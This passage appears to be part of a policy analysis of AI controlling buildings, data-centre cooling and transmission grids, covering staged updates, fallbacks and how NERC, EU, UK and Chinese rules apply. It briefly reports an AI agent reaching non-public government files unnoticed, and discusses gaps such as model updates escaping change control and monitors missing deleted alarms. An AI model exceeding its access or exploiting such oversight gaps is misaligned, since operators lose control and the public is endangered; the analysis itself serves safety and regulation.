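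Route Fifty (2019) describes an algorithm that strengthens the grid by adjusting generators in advance so that lines can withstand a 9 per cent jump in demand. In a model of the New England grid, it could raise operating costs by about 6 per cent. Adding random delays to the devices would probably be cheaper, but would not stop an attacker who could disable the delays.

### Requirements that grow with the consequences

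For an ordinary office, fixed limits and a working fallback controller are enough. A home in a harsh climate also needs the independent temperature protection described above. A data centre owner should find out which services depend on each hall, and should never update the AI at a main site and its backup site at the same time.

In hospitals and laboratories, a separate controller should maintain the pressure difference between rooms, and the AI should be unable to change the pressure target. The AI may still choose temperatures and chiller settings, provided that they can't reduce the airflow the pressure controller needs. The AI should have no authority over smoke control or other life-safety functions unless an independent body has certified it for that purpose. When the fire alarm sounds, the fire system should take over any shared fans, and the AI's commands should have no effect on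 them until someone resets the alarm.

A local distribution network needs its own load limit, even when the wider grid has spare capacity. If 100 homes on one transformer all start a 2 kW heat pump at once, they add 200 kW, which the transformer may not be sized to carry. On a transmission grid, conventional software should check the AI's proposals, and an operator should make any decisions that can wait for approval.

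Anyone who controls a large fleet should limit each batch of an update by its total power, not only by the number of devices. With a limit of 300 MW per batch, a tenth of Europe's reference incident, an update could reach 150,000 of the heat pumps at a time, and the full fleet would need 14 batches. The operator should wait long enough between batches to see how the devices behave, ideally in cold weather. The same procedure should apply to configuration files and forecasts, because either could make every device act at once.

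Even if devices install new software at different times, an instruction in it to start heating at 07:00 would make them all start together. Each device should therefore also add its own random delay before a large change, and the AI should not be able to remove that delay. The limit has to apply when load reconnects as well as when it disconnects, because NERC warns that uncontrolled reconnection can create a new imbalance. Someone also has to monitor the total across manufacturers, because five companies that each control only 800 MW could together shift 4 GW.

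If a cloud service fails and two million devices all return to the same heating schedule, the fallback causes the jump in demand it was supposed to prevent. Each device should keep its current state for a short, random time, if that is safe for the people in the house, and then change gradually. Using several fallback designs across the fleet would reduce the chance that one error affects every device.

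Urgent security fixes are a difficult exception, because a slow rollout leaves devices open to attack. The manufacturer can keep security fixes separate from changes to the AI, install them quickly, and restart each device at a random time over the next few hours. A fix that also changes when the heat pumps run should go through the slower procedure unless an attack is already under way.

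## Do existing laws and standards require enough?

Random delays, staged updates and independent cut-outs cost money, so whether owners adopt them depends partly on the law. Few laws mention AI that runs physical equipment, but many apply to the equipment, its operators or its network, whatever software is used. People who think these laws are enough say that a utility is responsible for a blackout whether an operator, a script or a neural network caused it. Critics reply that the laws are designed for software that behaves the same way until somebody changes it, and don't require evidence of how a learned model behaves.

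Three cases can test the two views against the rules as of December 2026: an optimiser that chooses chiller setpoints in an office, an autonomous system that cools a 60 MW commercial data centre, and a language-model agent that can switch lines in a transmission control room.

### The office chiller

In North America, the office owner must follow building, fire and equipment codes, which require protective devices on the chiller and give the fire system priority over shared fans. These requirements are the same however the BMS chooses a water temperature. The owner can replace the old control sequence with an AI without asking a regulator, as long as the protective devices stay in place.

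The EU's 2024 directive on the energy performance of buildings requires automatic controls in large non-residential buildings whose heating or air-conditioning systems exceed 290 kW, where this is technically and economically feasible. The threshold falls to 70 kW at the end of 2029. The controls must monitor, log and analyse energy use and allow it to be adjusted. But the directive doesn't require the owner to show that a learned controller keeps people comfortable or stays within its limits.

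The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter about protective functions. If a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it. A manufacturer could therefore need outside approval to replace a chiller's freeze cut-out with a learned predictor, but would not need it to let an AI choose setpoints if the cut-out was left unchanged.

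The regulation also covers changes made after the sale, including to software. If a change the manufacturer didn't plan for creates a hazard or increases an existing risk, and certain new protective measures become necessary, whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. An AI retrofit that makes a chiller's cut-out operate ten times as often might qualify. Most setpoint optimisers probably wouldn't, because they don't change the chiller's protection.

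Compensation law gives the supplier another reason to be careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they judge whether it is defective. But the directive covers injury and damage to private property, not discomfort, high electricity bills or damage to property used only for business.

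Existing rules are largely enough in this case. The worst likely result is a stuffy office, and the codes already protect against fire and equipment failure.

### Certified people in the control room

Far more rules apply to the transmission agent. NERC's standards for the US grid become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

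The standard PER-003 requires utilities to staff real-time operating positions with NERC-certified people. An AI can't be certified, so a utility can't leave an agent to run the control room alone. But the standard doesn't limit how much software may do while a certified operator is on duty. Automatic generation control already adjusts power stations without a person approving each signal. An agent could switch lines while a certified operator watched, and the utility could still meet the staffing requirement.

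Other standards cover how the grid is operated. Transmission operators must act to keep their area reliable. At least every 30 minutes, they must also assess the grid's condition and what would happen if an important element failed. These requirements apply whether a person or an agent last changed the grid, which supports the view that the rules already cover AI. But an agent that acted once a minute could take about 30 actions between two required assessments. Many control rooms assess the grid more often, but the standard doesn't require shorter intervals when software acts faster.

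NERC also learned from the failed alarms of 2003, and its standard TOP-010 requires transmission operators to have a monitor that warns them when their alarm processor fails. The monitor would catch a stalled program like FirstEnergy's, but it might not catch an agent that deletes a single alarm, because the processor would still be running normally.

None of these standards sets a maximum error rate for a learned model, requires tests in grid states missing from its training data, or limits the switching it may do. NERC doesn't prescribe such tests for most conventional software either, and leaves utilities to choose their tools. That approach is easier to defend for a program whose logic engineers can inspect than for a language model, which may respond differently when someone rewords its instructions.

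### Which computers the security standards cover

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity. CIP-002 requires utilities to identify the computer systems that matter to the grid and rate their impact as high, medium or low. A device counts if its loss or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes.

An agent that can open breakers would meet this test, because misuse could have an immediate effect, but a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand might not. Advisory tools whose recommendations operators carry out within minutes fall between the two. If operators approve the recommendations as a formality, the utility should rate such a tool as though it acted directly. On a strict reading, the tool can't harm the grid until a person acts, but in that case the person provides little protection.

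Small systems can also get a higher rating when they are counted together. For generation, a control centre reaches medium impact when it controls at least 1,500 MW in one interconnection. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that FERC staff found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' plants from one place. Together the plants met the criteria for medium impact, but each operator had rated its own systems low. An AI supplier that ran eight 200 MW plants from one platform would create the same problem. Each company might count only its own 200 MW, while one faulty update could affect all 1,600 MW.

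NERC's compliance-monitoring plan for 2027 includes this risk, the aggregation of control, under its security heading, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*. NERC's standards still don't apply to most fleets of household devices, because the manufacturers of devices such as heat pumps aren't normally registered with NERC.

Low-impact systems will also need stronger cybersecurity under CIP-003-11, which FERC approved in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). This would make it harder for an intruder to take over a small plant's controller. The rule does not address bad decisions by a controller that is working as its supplier intended.

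### What the 2026 audits found

FERC staff published their lessons from the 2026 CIP audits on 13 October. The audits covered several utilities and other registered companies between October 2025 and September 2026. Most of what the companies had in place met the mandatory requirements.

One of the three lessons was about AI. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. Ampyx Cyber adds that FERC staff called the tools "super intelligence" and gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples.

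The finding concerns general-purpose assistants, so it is not evidence that language models are switching power lines, but it does show that access is now a practical question. An assistant that reads a protected network diagram can reveal where an attack would do the most damage, even if it can't send commands.

The auditors tied the lesson to three requirements of CIP-004-7. R4 covers who may have access, R5 how the utility revokes it, and R6 access to protected information about grid computer systems. The standard is written for human users. Under R6, access means that "an individual has both the ability to obtain and use" the information, according to Texas RE's *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*. A utility grants access through specific actions, such as issuing a key or creating an account.

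Suppose an authorised engineer asks an AI assistant to summarise a protected diagram, and the assistant later uses the summary to answer an unauthorised colleague. The colleague has obtained the information, but nobody took a specific action to grant access. Another standard, CIP-011, still requires the utility to protect the information, so the leak isn't lawful merely because software caused it. But a quarterly check of user accounts could miss the leak.

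R5 raises a similar difficulty. When an employee leaves, the utility has to remove certain kinds of access within 24 hours. An agent doesn't leave in the same way. Its task may end, its supplier may replace the model, or the engineer who set it up may change jobs while the agent's account stays active. The utility can solve this by naming an owner for every agent and ending the agent's access when its task ends, but it has to apply rules about employees by analogy.

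The audit report doesn't change the standards. Staff recommended some voluntary practices, and the previous year's edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), explains that such staff reports do not bind the Commission. In that edition, staff also recommended due diligence on outside companies, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). This advice is especially relevant to a utility that rents its model from a cloud provider.

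### Does a vendor's model update count as a change?

For medium- and high-impact systems, CIP-010-4 requires a utility to keep a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and installed security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline.

Ampyx Cyber argues that a supplier can update a model without changing any of the five items in a CIP-010 baseline. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the utility's own software, ports and patches may all stay the same while the agent's answers change. On this reading, the update can bypass CIP-010 even if it leads the agent to choose a different power line to switch.

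The table applies the baseline to other changes a utility might face. It is an interpretation of the standard, and an auditor could read some cases differently.

| Change | Does it depart from the CIP-010-4 baseline? |
|---|---|
| The utility installs a new version of the agent's software | Yes |
| The agent needs a new open network port | Yes |
| The supplier updates a cloud model under the same name | Probably not |
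| The utility loads new model weights into unchanged software | Unclear, as it depends on whether weights count as software |
| An engineer rewrites the agent's instructions | Probably not |
| The agent's existing account gains permission to switch lines | Probably not, though access rules may apply |

Critics are right that the standard has a gap. A new model or new instructions may need no authorisation under it, although these are two of the changes most likely to alter an agent's decisions. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that the supplier may also switch on a feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier.

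If every model update counted as a change, CIP-010 would require the utility to check that the update hadn't weakened its security controls and, for high-impact systems, to test it before use. But a new model could pass those checks with every password and firewall intact and still recommend a switching plan that breaks the N−1 rule. To catch that, the utility would also have to repeat its tests of the agent's decisions, which the standard doesn't require.

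Utilities can do this without waiting for NERC. Ampyx Cyber recommends recording the model's identity and version date, the validation results, and the decision on whether to return to the old version. It also recommends reviewing approval again when an agent's permissions, data connections or human approval points change. Ampyx sells compliance advice, but the list is sensible and would cost little compared with an outage. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of a model change and keep the old model available until the tests are finished.

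### The data centre as a customer of the grid

The 60 MW data centre is a customer, and NERC's standards have mainly bound the companies that own and operate the grid. This is changing because of the sudden losses of load in Virginia. In 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert on computational loads, the highest of its three alert levels, setting out actions it considers essential. Utilities have to report how they have responded, but the alert doesn't have the force of a reliability standard.

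NERC is also developing standards for computational loads of 50 MW or more, which would cover this data centre. They were still proposals in December 2026. A standard becomes mandatory in the United States only after NERC's board adopts it and FERC approves it.

These measures protect the grid from data centres that disconnect together when the voltage dips, whatever software runs their cooling. A site could stay connected through every dip and still overheat because its AI chose a bad setpoint. The threshold also leaves out smaller sites that behave alike, so ten 40 MW data centres with the same settings could disconnect 400 MW of load at once, even though each is below the threshold.

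In Texas, Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new loads of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets the utility curtail them in a grid emergency. If the hypothetical data centre were that large, its cooling system would therefore have to cope with a sudden switch to backup power. The law makes such a switch more likely, but it does not require a test of how the cooling AI would handle one.

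No general US rule requires a data centre operator to show that its fallback controller can take over before the servers overheat. Customers may demand this in contracts, and the operator loses money when the fallback fails. Those incentives are strong, but they didn't prevent the ten-hour outage at CME. A contract also protects only the customers who negotiated it, and people who depend on a hospital's or an exchange's servers can't influence its terms.

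### New York asks for an inventory

State regulators are starting by asking where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI and how much human oversight each has. The utilities also had to disclose their "pre-deployment testing, human oversight protocols, override capabilities" and other safeguards, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. Both filings were due on 16 November unless the Commission granted an extension.

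The order doesn't set a minimum for testing or a maximum time for an override. A utility that reports weak safeguards has still complied, although the Commission will compare the utility's answers with its duty to provide safe and reliable service. Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the state's staff, called it "step zero".

An inventory can also go out of date quickly. Commission chair Rory Christian said utilities would report twice a year, but the order's text requires only the two filings. Ampyx Cyber compares this with an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government Medicare statistics site on 18 June and OpenAI didn't learn of it until 11 August. A utility usually knows less about a supplier's agent than the developer does, so even a six-month reporting cycle could leave a dangerous change unnoticed for a long time.

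Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry into AI in planning, storm response, plant operations and other utility work, and scheduled a workshop for October.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the government's power to limit private computing, but it also covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. The company that deploys the AI must write a reasonable risk-management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Act requires this policy only after deployment, which is too late for an AI agent that runs a transmission grid, because it could cause a blackout in its first hour.

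### When the EU counts an AI as a safety component

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. A data centre that sells its services can be part of critical digital infrastructure. The chiller optimiser in an ordinary office would usually not count as high-risk, because the office isn't part of that infrastructure.

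The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. An AI that trips a breaker when a line overheats meets the first criterion. A transmission agent that switches lines to prevent overloads probably meets at least one, since a wrong action could black out a city. A demand forecast that helps staff buy electricity probably meets neither.

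It is difficult to say whether the cooling optimiser is a safety component. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but the Act's definition also covers systems whose failure endangers property, and the servers may overheat if the optimiser fails. Recital 55, which helps courts interpret the Act, points towards a narrower reading that would exclude an optimiser that only chooses efficient setpoints. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect critical infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as the fire alarm controls of a cloud computing centre.

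The operator's other safeguards affect whether the Act classes an optimiser as high-risk. If a separate controller takes over before the hall overheats, the operator can argue that a failure of the AI doesn't endanger anything. The operator loses that argument if it removes the controller because the AI seems reliable. This gives operators a good incentive to keep an independent fallback. But an optimiser outside the high-risk category also escapes the Act's logging and oversight duties, so an outsider may have no way to check whether the fallback works.

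If a utility takes a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk and gives it a high-risk job, such as switching transmission lines, the utility can count as its provider under the Act. The utility would then have to assess the risks, prepare technical documents and show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements, instead of relying on the company that built the model to do this.

### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

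Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also make overseers aware of automation bias.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, so an agent could act inside fixed limits if someone could intervene effectively. It doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to intervene, but it does require safeguards that suit the risk and the degree of autonomy. A stop button alone would be poor protection for a server hall that can overheat within minutes, or for a grid, which has no safe state to halt in.

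High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the companies that use them generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a wrong switching action, but it may be too short to reveal faults that develop slowly in a cooling plant. For example, comparing a chiller's behaviour this summer with last summer's would require records going back more than a year.

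The AI Act is clearer than CIP-010 about continued learning. A provider can describe planned changes in its first assessment, and changes within that description don't require a new one. Daily retraining like that in the 2022 cooling trials could therefore continue if the provider had described how it would work and how the system would keep meeting the requirements. An unplanned change that affects compliance or gives the AI a new purpose requires another assessment.

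Providers of AI for critical infrastructure normally assess their own systems and don't need approval from an outside body, which is a weaker check than supporters of certification would like. A provider must notify the authorities within two days of learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of the duties for high-risk AI systems applied in December 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator who installs an AI cooling system in 2026 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties.

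### Cybersecurity and grid rules in Europe

Until then, European owners have to rely mainly on other laws. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers electricity companies, district heating and cooling, and companies that offer data centre services. It doesn't treat a company's own server room as a data centre service. Companies it covers have to manage risks from suppliers, maintain their systems securely and plan for continuity. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month.

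The more detailed rules for data centre providers also require them to protect their facilities from failures of utilities such as ventilation and air conditioning. An operator could hardly meet this duty while ignoring an AI that controls the cooling. But the rules don't define how much evidence is enough, and an operator might satisfy an inspector with spare chillers and a maintenance contract.

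An EU regulation from 2017 requires transmission operators to analyse possible failures and to train and certify their real-time staff. As in North America, the agent's owner remains responsible for keeping the grid secure. A 2024 code adds cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, these laws would apply to the agent from its first day, but they let the utility decide how to test the agent's decisions.

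### Voluntary frameworks, and rules in the UK and China

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, describes how organisations can identify, measure and manage AI risks, but it is voluntary and applies to every kind of AI. In 2026 NIST outlined a version for critical infrastructure in a concept note. That version could carry legal weight if a regulator or a state law referred to it, as Montana's act does with the general framework. The international guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology and NERC's white paper are more relevant to the three cases, but neither is binding. IEC and ISO standards bind an owner only where a law, contract or product approval requires them.

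Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties for critical infrastructure. Its 2018 cybersecurity regulations cover large electricity companies, and 2025 guidance from the energy regulator Ofgem on the ethical use of AI adds no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the regulations to data centres of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs one only for itself. It would also cover companies that can remotely control at least 300 MW of customers' electrical load. That would include the operator of a large heat-pump fleet, which NERC's standards mostly don't cover, but the bill's requirements would apply only to security.

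China's regulations on power monitoring systems, in force since January 2025, require utilities to divide their networks into zones and put special isolation devices between the control zone and ordinary business systems. A cloud-based agent on the business side could not send switching commands directly into the control zone, but an agent installed inside the zone would face fewer obstacles. A 2025 national policy encourages utilities to use AI across the energy system, including in grid operation.

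### The three cases compared

Existing law mostly controls who may operate a system, who may access it and who is liable for damage. It does least to ensure that the AI's decisions are safe, and model updates widen this gap because the owner may not know that anything has changed. A NERC requirement to repeat decision tests after any change to a model, its instructions or its permissions would fix much of this for grid control rooms, where a failure would do the most harm. For data centres, it would be more useful to require proof that the fallback works quickly enough to keep the hall from overheating.

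| | Office chiller optimiser | 60 MW data centre cooling | Transmission agent that can switch lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in North America | Building, fire and equipment codes | The same codes, contracts and the utility's connection terms | Certified operators, regular grid assessments and CIP security standards |
| Binding in the EU | Building automation rules, with new machinery rules from January 2027 | The same, plus NIS2 if it sells data centre services | NIS2, grid operation rules and the electricity cybersecurity code |
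| EU AI Act from December 2027 | Usually outside the high-risk category | Disputed, and depends partly on the fallback | Probably high-risk |
| Voluntary | NIST's framework and most IEC and ISO standards | The same, plus the 2025 joint guidance | The same, plus NERC's white paper and FERC staff's recommendations |
| Proposed | Nothing specific to this case | NERC standards for computational loads of 50 MW or more | NIST's profile for critical infrastructure |
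| Missing | Little, if separate protection stays in place | A tested takeover time and a duty to report AI-related cooling failures | Tests of the agent's decisions before use and after every model update |
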